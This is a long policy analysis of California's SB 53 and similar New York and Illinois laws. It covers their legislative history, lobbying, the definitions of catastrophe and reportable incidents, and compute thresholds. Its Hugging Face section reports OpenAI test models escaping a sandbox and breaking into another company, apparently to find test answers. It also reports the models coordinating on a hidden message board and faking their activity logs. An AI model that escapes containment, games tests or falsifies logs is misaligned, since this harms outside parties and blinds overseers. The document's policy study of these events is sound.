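In early 2025, SB 53 contained little more than protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. Wiener added the reporting duties in July, after the final report, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators thought of them. He announced the new text with the words "No liability". The bill would penalize companies for failing to publish or report, but would not make them liable for harm their models caused.

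The bill shrank again in early September. The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen changes and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns".

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 before the September changes | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | From 2030 | None |
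| Who updates the bill's coverage | A state board | The attorney general | The Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Other cuts were less visible. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally, but only to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who discovers a danger has less legal protection than an employee. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.

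The casualty threshold for a catastrophe changed in the opposite direction, from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in July to more than 50 by September. However, the July text also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final text counts only harm from a single incident.

Legislators did not always follow the working group's report. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but legislators dropped the audits. It had also warned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. But legislators responded to their critics by raising a threshold of this kind fivefold.

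The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted that warning in a joint letter against the bill. They wanted the bill to focus on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, and asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. After the September concessions, they still opposed the bill unless it changed further. Anthropic supported it, arguing that without such a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

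The committee held its hearing on 11 September, when the amended text had been in print for less than a week. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

### What the documents show about influence

A statute's opening findings give the legislature's official reasons for passing it. The findings in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, cite the working group, its report and testimony at legislative hearings. They also state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. They mention no open letter. The finding closest to the researchers' warnings states that "there is concern" about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but does not attribute the concern to anyone.

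The staff analysis that legislators had refers more openly to researchers' warnings. It cites the extinction statement once, in a discussion of loss of control. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and relies heavily on the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led. Much of the rest describes experiments. In one classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it is weak evidence that chatbots add to the risk, but it is easy for a busy legislator to remember.

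These documents show which sources the legislature wanted to rely on in public, but not what first made Wiener or his colleagues care. Because the governor had demanded science in his veto, a bill's author had good reason to cite the governor's own experts and leave out a petition. The experts' report cannot explain why the effort began, because SB 1047 came more than a year before it.

A copied detail can be better evidence of influence than a citation. In a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and his co-authors suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number that October, with the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 contains both. The drafters may never have read the paper, but they plainly did not choose the number independently.

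The available documents show the industry's influence most clearly. The committee explicitly says that the September changes responded to the bill's opponents, but no comparable official statement connects a clause to an open letter.

The register of SB 53's supporters fills in some of what the bill's findings omit. It includes the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. It does not include the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced that arm as a sponsor of SB 53, alongside two of the earlier bill's other sponsors. The centre's newsletter called SB 53 a "weaker sequel".

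### Briefings behind closed doors

Legislators also hear warnings in private. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Just over a third of them sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

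She estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Members of the Commons typically have three to five staff, most of them busy with local problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask basic questions, and several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

The extinction statement was her main tool. If she said on her own that AI might cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it with little authority. So she read out the statement and handed over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians scanned it and stopped at names they knew, such as Bill Gates. The statement's vagueness didn't matter in these meetings because she was there to explain it.

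One in three of the politicians she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for regulation of the most powerful systems. People had told the group beforehand that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded. The campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026.

The figures come from the campaign itself and cover only people who accepted a meeting. She had no comparison group of parliamentarians who received the same request without a briefing, so the briefing may have persuaded far fewer than a third of those she met. But signing one's own name is stronger evidence of support than polite interest, though much weaker than voting for a law. The British government has still not introduced a bill on frontier models.

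### Which warnings move the public

Campaigners who want voters to press their representatives may need a different message. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. The lab had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act.

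On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These are relative scores, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behaviour as well as intentions. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by a think tank, a campaign agency and a non-profit that works on public awareness of AI, suggests why. People avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see no place for themselves in a story where everyone dies. The explanation is plausible, but it also suits organisations that want to campaign on more immediate harms.

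In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about AI causing human extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about AI's present harms. This weakens the argument that such warnings distract from those harms, at least for individual readers. Legislatures have limited time, however, and the experiments did not test whether warnings about catastrophe displace present harms from their agendas.

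García Martínez's experience and the British trial are compatible. Reading a list of Nobel laureates with a patient adviser is very different from reading it alone as a member of the public, and signing a campaign statement takes less effort than keeping up political pressure.

It is also uncertain how much public attention influences legislators. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared weekly counts of 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of the US Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22.4%. The relationship in the other direction was tiny, at 2.4%.

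Schiff then separated the messages by subject. Public talk about AI and the economy predicted more such talk in Congress. Public talk about ethics, a category that included safety, had no statistically significant effect. Yet over those three years, ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what Congress wrote about AI, so members must have got the subject from another source, perhaps experts or advocacy groups.

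The missing effect may be partly due to small numbers, since Congress averaged only two messages a week about ethics. People who use the hashtag #AI are also hardly typical citizens. Schiff cautions against reading the results as cause and effect, because an outside event could have prompted both sides to post. His data also end when few voters had used a chatbot, more than three years before the pause letter. They are a reason to doubt that public alarm alone leads to legislation, but they don't show what the warnings of 2023 achieved.

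### The charge of a small, rich network

Critics say that the people who carry these warnings depend on too few donors. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was financing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation has also given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety. The critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative catastrophes and steer it towards licences that favour the largest companies. Horizon replied that it brings technical expertise into government and does not promote one view of the risks.

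SB 53's list of supporters has 56 entries, compared with nine for the opponents. That count overstates the number of independent supporters, because Encode appears under three names and many of the others are small AI safety organisations that belong to the same network. But the list also includes the state's labour federation, an ironworkers' council, parents' groups and the University of California. Trade unions have their own reasons, unrelated to AI safety donors, for wanting to know what technology companies are doing.

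Defenders of the network also point to its small size. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march*, put civic work on AI safety at less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The figure reflects the imbalance between building AI and scrutinising it, but most AI funding buys chips, buildings and engineers. Comparing what each side spends on politics would be a fairer way to judge political influence.

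The industry's opponents of regulation also had more money here. Leading the Future, a super PAC, raised $125 million in 2025. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE bill. The *New York Times* had reported that Leading the Future and another group financed by Meta might spend up to a combined $200 million on the 2026 elections.

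Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, although Public First Action has other donors. The largest known gift on the side of regulation therefore came from an AI company, so the dispute is not simply between industry and safety campaigners. It is hard to tell whether these sums changed any votes on frontier AI, because a legislator who has seen a colleague targeted may drop a bill before anyone sees a draft.

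### Advisers who change employers

The organisations involved are tied by people who move between them, as well as by money. The list of contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of November 2026 on putting SB 53 into practice, includes several examples. Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, is at OpenAI. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins have joined Coefficient Giving, the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. Michael Chen works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Mark Ghilarducci, another adviser, used to run that office.

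The list gives only rough dates for the moves, but it shows that these contributors finished their work on the report before they changed jobs. Nothing in it suggests that a future employer influenced a recommendation. Still, an expert who expects to look for work at an AI company or a large foundation has a reason not to offend either, even if no one applies pressure.

A ban on such moves would make it harder for the Office of Emergency Services to find experts. The office was set up to deal with fires, floods and earthquakes, and it now has to judge whether a model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Few people have studied that question, and most of them have worked for a company, a foundation or a research group funded by one. California could instead require them to disclose past employers and funders, and to stand aside from reports about a company they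 have recently worked for or are negotiating with.

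## How statutes define a catastrophe and a reportable incident

Most of California's SB 53 depends on how it defines catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks but need not cover others. The definition also determines which risk assessments the developer must summarise when it releases a model, and which dangers an employee can report with protection against retaliation. A separate list of critical safety incidents determines which events a developer must report to the state, and that list also refers to the definition.

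### The tests in California's definition

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to meet five tests:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the cost of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
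- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the act's wording, a model likely to break into one computer without supervision poses a catastrophic risk only if the break-in also threatens more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. Some published summaries get this wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, lists the harm figures and the kinds of conduct as alternatives joined by "or", which would make the break-in a catastrophic risk even if the damage came to a few dollars.

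The words "materially contribute" mean the model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. If a terrorist killed people by releasing a virus, a model that had helped with a difficult step could still have contributed materially.

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage do not, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. The act doesn't define "serious injury", "single incident" or "cyberattack", so a court may have to define them.

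Property can be intangible, so destroyed data or software could count as damage, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. If an attack on a bank destroyed records worth $300 million and cut the bank's market value by $5 billion, the damage under the act would be $300 million.

The list of conduct includes a model helping a human make a weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang used a model to attack a hospital network, supervised every step, and 60 patients died. The state could argue that the model evaded its developer's control when the gang bypassed its safeguards, but the act refers to evasion by the model, not by its users. This gap matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected a deadly AI event to come from cyberattacks or from errors in critical infrastructure.

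The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially to it. The last exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires the model to contribute materially.

### Where the numbers came from

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill listed these kinds of conduct because each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might point someone to articles about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model could combine the information and guide the person through the work. The list is therefore meant to cover marginal risk.

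Neither the committee's explanation of the definition nor the act's findings include a reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. The casualty figure halved between July and September 2025, so it probably came from negotiation rather than calculation.

The exact threshold hardly matters when a developer assesses a model before release, because no test can distinguish a model that could help kill 40 people from one that could help kill 60. It matters much more after an event, when investigators have counted the victims and a developer has to decide whether to report it.

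### The other American texts

New York's legislature wrote its own definition before adopting California's. The RAISE bill it passed in 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), follows California's SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315 has a definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

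| Text | Harm | The model's part in it | Normal time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Critical harm", such as mass death or crippled public infrastructure | Causes or materially enables it | 72 hours |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Materially contributes, through listed conduct | 15 days |
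| New York RAISE bill, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage; no single-incident rule | Causes or materially enables it, through a weapon or an unsupervised crime | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Same figures as SB 53, in a single incident | Nearly the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

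The description of the harm SB 1047 covers comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and the information on the bill's reporting deadline comes from the Future of Privacy Forum.

New York's first version was broader than California's in some ways. It covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as long as the model acted without meaningful human intervention. If an unsupervised model had caused $2 billion of damage by starting fires, New York's version would have covered it, because arson is such a crime. Arson is not on California's list, so California would have to show that the model had carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

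In other ways the first version was narrower. It had no separate category for a model evading control. Harm inflicted by a human counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Under this test, which SB 53 lacks, a developer could have argued that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped a determined terrorist.

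Because the three states use nearly the same definition, a company can assess each model once for all of them. But their laws also share the definition's gaps, including the one for cyberattacks directed by humans.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, tricks 40,000 small businesses into paying false invoices of $50,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, and California's list includes theft by false pretence. But no single theft comes near $1 billion, so the state would have to persuade a court that the whole campaign was one incident. The developer could reply that the July 2025 draft covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" and that the legislature removed those words. This argument is strong because courts often treat a deletion as evidence of what lawmakers intended. New York's first version had no single-incident rule,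 so it would have covered the campaign.

In another hypothetical case, a model repeats a passage about a poison from a chemistry textbook, and a reader uses it to hurt 60 people. The exclusion for public information applies. It would not apply if the model collected fragments from dozens of papers, corrected their mistakes and answered the reader's questions. Each fragment is public, but nobody has published the corrected collection, and the committee's comparison with a search engine suggests that lawmakers meant to cover this kind of help.

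The exclusion applies only if the other source is not a foundation model, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The rule is less clear once someone posts the chatbot's answer on a website, because a developer could argue that the website is now the source. If a court agreed, each leak of dangerous information from one model would make it easier for the next developer to disregard the same danger.

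Finally, suppose that over 15 years companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until nobody can run the power grid, the banks or the army without them. People agree to each step and no one dies, but they can no longer reverse the process. Many researchers would call this an existential catastrophe. SB 53's definition would not cover it, because there is no incident, casualty or property damage, and the systems did not evade human control but were given it. If a government later tried to take back control and a system resisted, killing more than 50 people, the definition could apply, but by then it would be too late for a safety framework to help.

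### Which warnings the definition leaves out

SB 53 covers some of the ways AI could cause human extinction. An engineered virus that killed everyone would meet the casualty threshold if a model had given expert-level help. But the act puts extinction in the same category as 51 serious injuries and imposes no heavier duty for it. A developer's framework may set several tiers of danger, but the act does not require more than one.

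The definition does not cover the propaganda and job losses that the 2023 pause letter warned about. It also does not cover environmental damage, disinformation, racism or sexism, which critics told CalMatters should have been included. Legislators knew about many of these harms. The Assembly Committee's analysis discussed chatbots' persuasive power, the disruption of work and the concentration of the industry in a few companies, but the bill's definition covered none of these.

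"Pacing the Frontier" describes the danger of runaway progress in automated AI research, which is also missing from California's list of conduct. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, which gives the state some information about automated research. But the developer has to consider only whether that research could lead to one of the listed disasters, not whether it is moving too fast for anyone to supervise.

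A narrow definition lets a company organise tests around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and lets a court tell whether it did so. It would be much harder to test a model for its effect on democracy, or to prove that one developer had caused that effect. Other laws can deal with discrimination and fraud, and some already do. Omitting the gradual loss of control is worse, because no comparable body of law covers it.

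### The four reportable incidents

A developer has to assess a catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a critical safety incident is something that has already happened. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
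- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen weights or loss of control become reportable if even one person is injured. Financial damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion and fits the definition of a catastrophe. A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control that broke a technician's arm, but not one that destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, unless the model had also deceived its developer. An earlier draft was broader. The Assembly Committee's list of September 2025 changes meant to satisfy opponents includes one that limited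 some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The whistleblower part of SB 53 has a slightly different list of incidents, which includes stolen weights if they lead to property damage. The difference has a limited effect because the list only determines which employees are protected. So an employee whose job is to prevent thefts that would cause only financial loss can be a protected whistleblower, even though the developer doesn't have to report those thefts.

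### Deadlines and what a report contains

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel for these reports. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

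New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the amended RAISE text, in a bill before the New York State Assembly, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief standard in negotiations. Illinois also uses a reasonable-belief standard, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains, and requires developers to inform both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

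The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that an incident has occurred, and its engineers take three weeks to confirm it. In New York the report is due on 4 March. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March, which would give it until 6 April.

All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the rule in California and New York applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and most kinds of incident require harm to have happened. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to cut power to a hospital, the event might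 not qualify until somebody had been hurt. The Assembly Committee gave the example of a developer that detects its model has helped create a biological weapon, but the wording may not cover that before anyone uses the weapon. This gap matters because a developer unwilling to call the police voluntarily might have no legal duty to do so.

Little of this information reaches the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. The office and the attorney general may choose to share individual reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies.

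### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions and reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

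Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it five days later. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it acknowledged noticing irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

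### Applying the four kinds

In the July legal analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that three of the four kinds of reportable incident clearly did not apply. Nobody was physically injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control. The attack did involve conduct on the catastrophe list, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But the financial damage was limited, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. If the definition were misread as requiring either the harm figures or the conduct, rather than both, the same attack would have been a catastrophe.

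Only the provision on deceiving the developer requires no injury or financial loss. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might only have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding about faked logs makes deception much easier to argue, since activity logs are one of the main ways a developer monitors its agents. A lawyer for OpenAI could still question whether the agents faked the logs to avoid monitoring or for another reason, such as satisfying the test's scoring system.

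The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exception covers only evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and as far as anyone has reported, it didn't intend the agents to escape, attack another company or falsify records.

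The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argued that a break-in with no injuries and limited losses falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that most improvements in AI could increase the risk to some degree. However, hundreds of agents had worked together to attack a real company while hiding some of what they did. The same behaviour might have killed people if the target had been a hospital or a power company. The act doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as material, or what to compare it with.

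After the August findings, the argument for a duty to report is stronger than it looked in July, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

### Whether OpenAI made a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood published their findings about two weeks later, so there was much less public evidence of deception when he spoke. If OpenAI learned later that its agents had falsified logs, it might have had to reconsider whether the incident qualified.

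According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That could mean anything from a phone call to a full written account. There is no public confirmation that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, but such reports are confidential, so it may have filed one.

SB 53 also did not cover the hacking incidents at Anthropic and Meta, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

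### Whether the bar is too high

The main criticism is that the law requires information when the state is least likely to need it. If an AI model killed more than 50 people, the government would learn of it without a report. Arnold and Llerena also object that the duty to report often begins only after a developer has answered a difficult question, such as whether a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, even though reports are supposed to help the government answer those questions.

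They would have developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal a dangerous ability or a security failure. They would also give officials power to investigate, because a short statement about the Hugging Face attack need not include much of what mattered, such as how difficult the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, or how long OpenAI took to notice.

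New York's first version would have partly done this. It required a report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, when someone stole or misused its weights, or when important controls failed, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The attack on Hugging Face involved both autonomous behaviour and a failure of controls. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of deception. When New York adopted California's definition, it kept its short reporting deadline but dropped this longer list of reportable events.

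Senator Wiener has defended SB 53 as a strong law but believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. In response to critics, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of the rule at issue, because the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't include the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The legislature would have to reconsider those on its own initiative. New York's new AI office, by contrast, can recommend changes to any part of its law.

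California's Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow duty by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A broader duty could easily produce more reports than a small office can read. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If five developers each ran 10,000 tests of agents a year, and an agent tried to leave its permitted environment in 1% of them, a duty to report every attempt would produce 500 reports a year. Ziosi and her co-authors list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

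A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they would have to report only the problems they found. A state database describing weaknesses at every leading AI company would be an attractive target for hackers.

The burden on companies is a weaker argument for a high reporting threshold, because California requires only a date, two short explanations and a note on internal use. The concern about too many reports is more serious, but it justifies excluding failed attempts, not successful attacks on outsiders. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring little information about a wide range of events and more demanding disclosures only for the worst. They would also let companies file a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency.

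In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring anyone to prove deception or estimate catastrophic risk.

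The proposal still has a gap because it covers only incidents that expose confidential information. It would not cover a model that broke into a power company and shut down its equipment without exposing any data. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would cover both attacks and still exclude the hundreds of failed attempts that never get beyond a developer's own computers.

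## How statutes decide which models and companies are covered

California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For developers' duties to publish and report, the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, although its whistleblower rules use a wider definition. A model trained with less computation would fall outside the safety framework that the act requires, even if it could help a terrorist kill thousands of people. A foundation model has broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks, so a model built only to design proteins would probably not qualify, however much computation went into it.

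### Why drafters count computation

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to pass 10^26 operations, before the model is ready for release. The law can apply this early because a developer has to book chips and electricity well before training starts, and so knows roughly how many operations the run will take. A threshold based on test scores or customer numbers couldn't apply at that stage, because nobody can test or use a model that doesn't exist yet.

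Models trained with more computation have also tended to be more capable. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* attributes most progress in AI to scaling, which means using more resources for training. On that view, the frontier models at any given time are generally those trained with the most computation.

The cost of computation keeps small firms below the statutory thresholds. SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Few start-ups or universities can spend that much, so the rest won't cross the threshold by accident and can tell they are exempt without legal advice. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

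A FLOP is a single operation, whereas FLOPS usually means the number of operations a computer performs each second. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) confused the two in its July analysis, which describes California's threshold as 10^26 operations per second. The act's threshold is 10^26 operations in total, which a computer that fast would perform in one second. A slow cluster running for a year can reach the same total as a fast one running for a month.

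### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The order counted both integer arithmetic, which uses whole numbers, and floating-point arithmetic, which allows fractions, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching between them. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. SB 53 has no separate threshold for such models. Both of the order's thresholds were provisional, because it told the Commerce Department to set its own and keep them up to date.

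President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but its main threshold, 10^26 operations, had already appeared in state legislation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the high thresholds in US bills as inspired by the order in *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 1047 combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test, and SB 53 later combined it with a revenue test. Ziosi and her co-authors write that SB 53 then inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act in the US House also covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By late November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revised version.

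New York's legislature first wrote a more complicated test. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, before the agreed amendments. A model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. A cheaper model could also qualify if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model.

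The documents give little reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. "Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung et al., July 2023) offered the number only as an example. The California committee noted that it matched a figure in SB 1047 and was ten times the European threshold, which shows where the number came from but doesn't explain why danger should begin there. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known frontier model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The executive order's threshold was about five times higher, so it applied to the next generation of models.

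The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. After negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, the European Commission explained that this threshold would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission therefore chose the number by looking at existing models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets a presidential decree set the threshold, and the government's 2025 draft set it at 10^26.

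Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute. It bases its thresholds on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but doesn't publish a calculation. A threshold this low would cover some efficient rivals as well as Anthropic itself, so the company's motives are mixed.

| Text | Training computation | Money |
|---|---|---|
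| Executive Order 14110, 2023, revoked 2025 | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10^25 | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, before its amendments | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Computing cost above $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled model |
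| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | $500 million in annual AI revenue, or $1 billion a year on research and development |

### Estimating a model's computation

An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the computation with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

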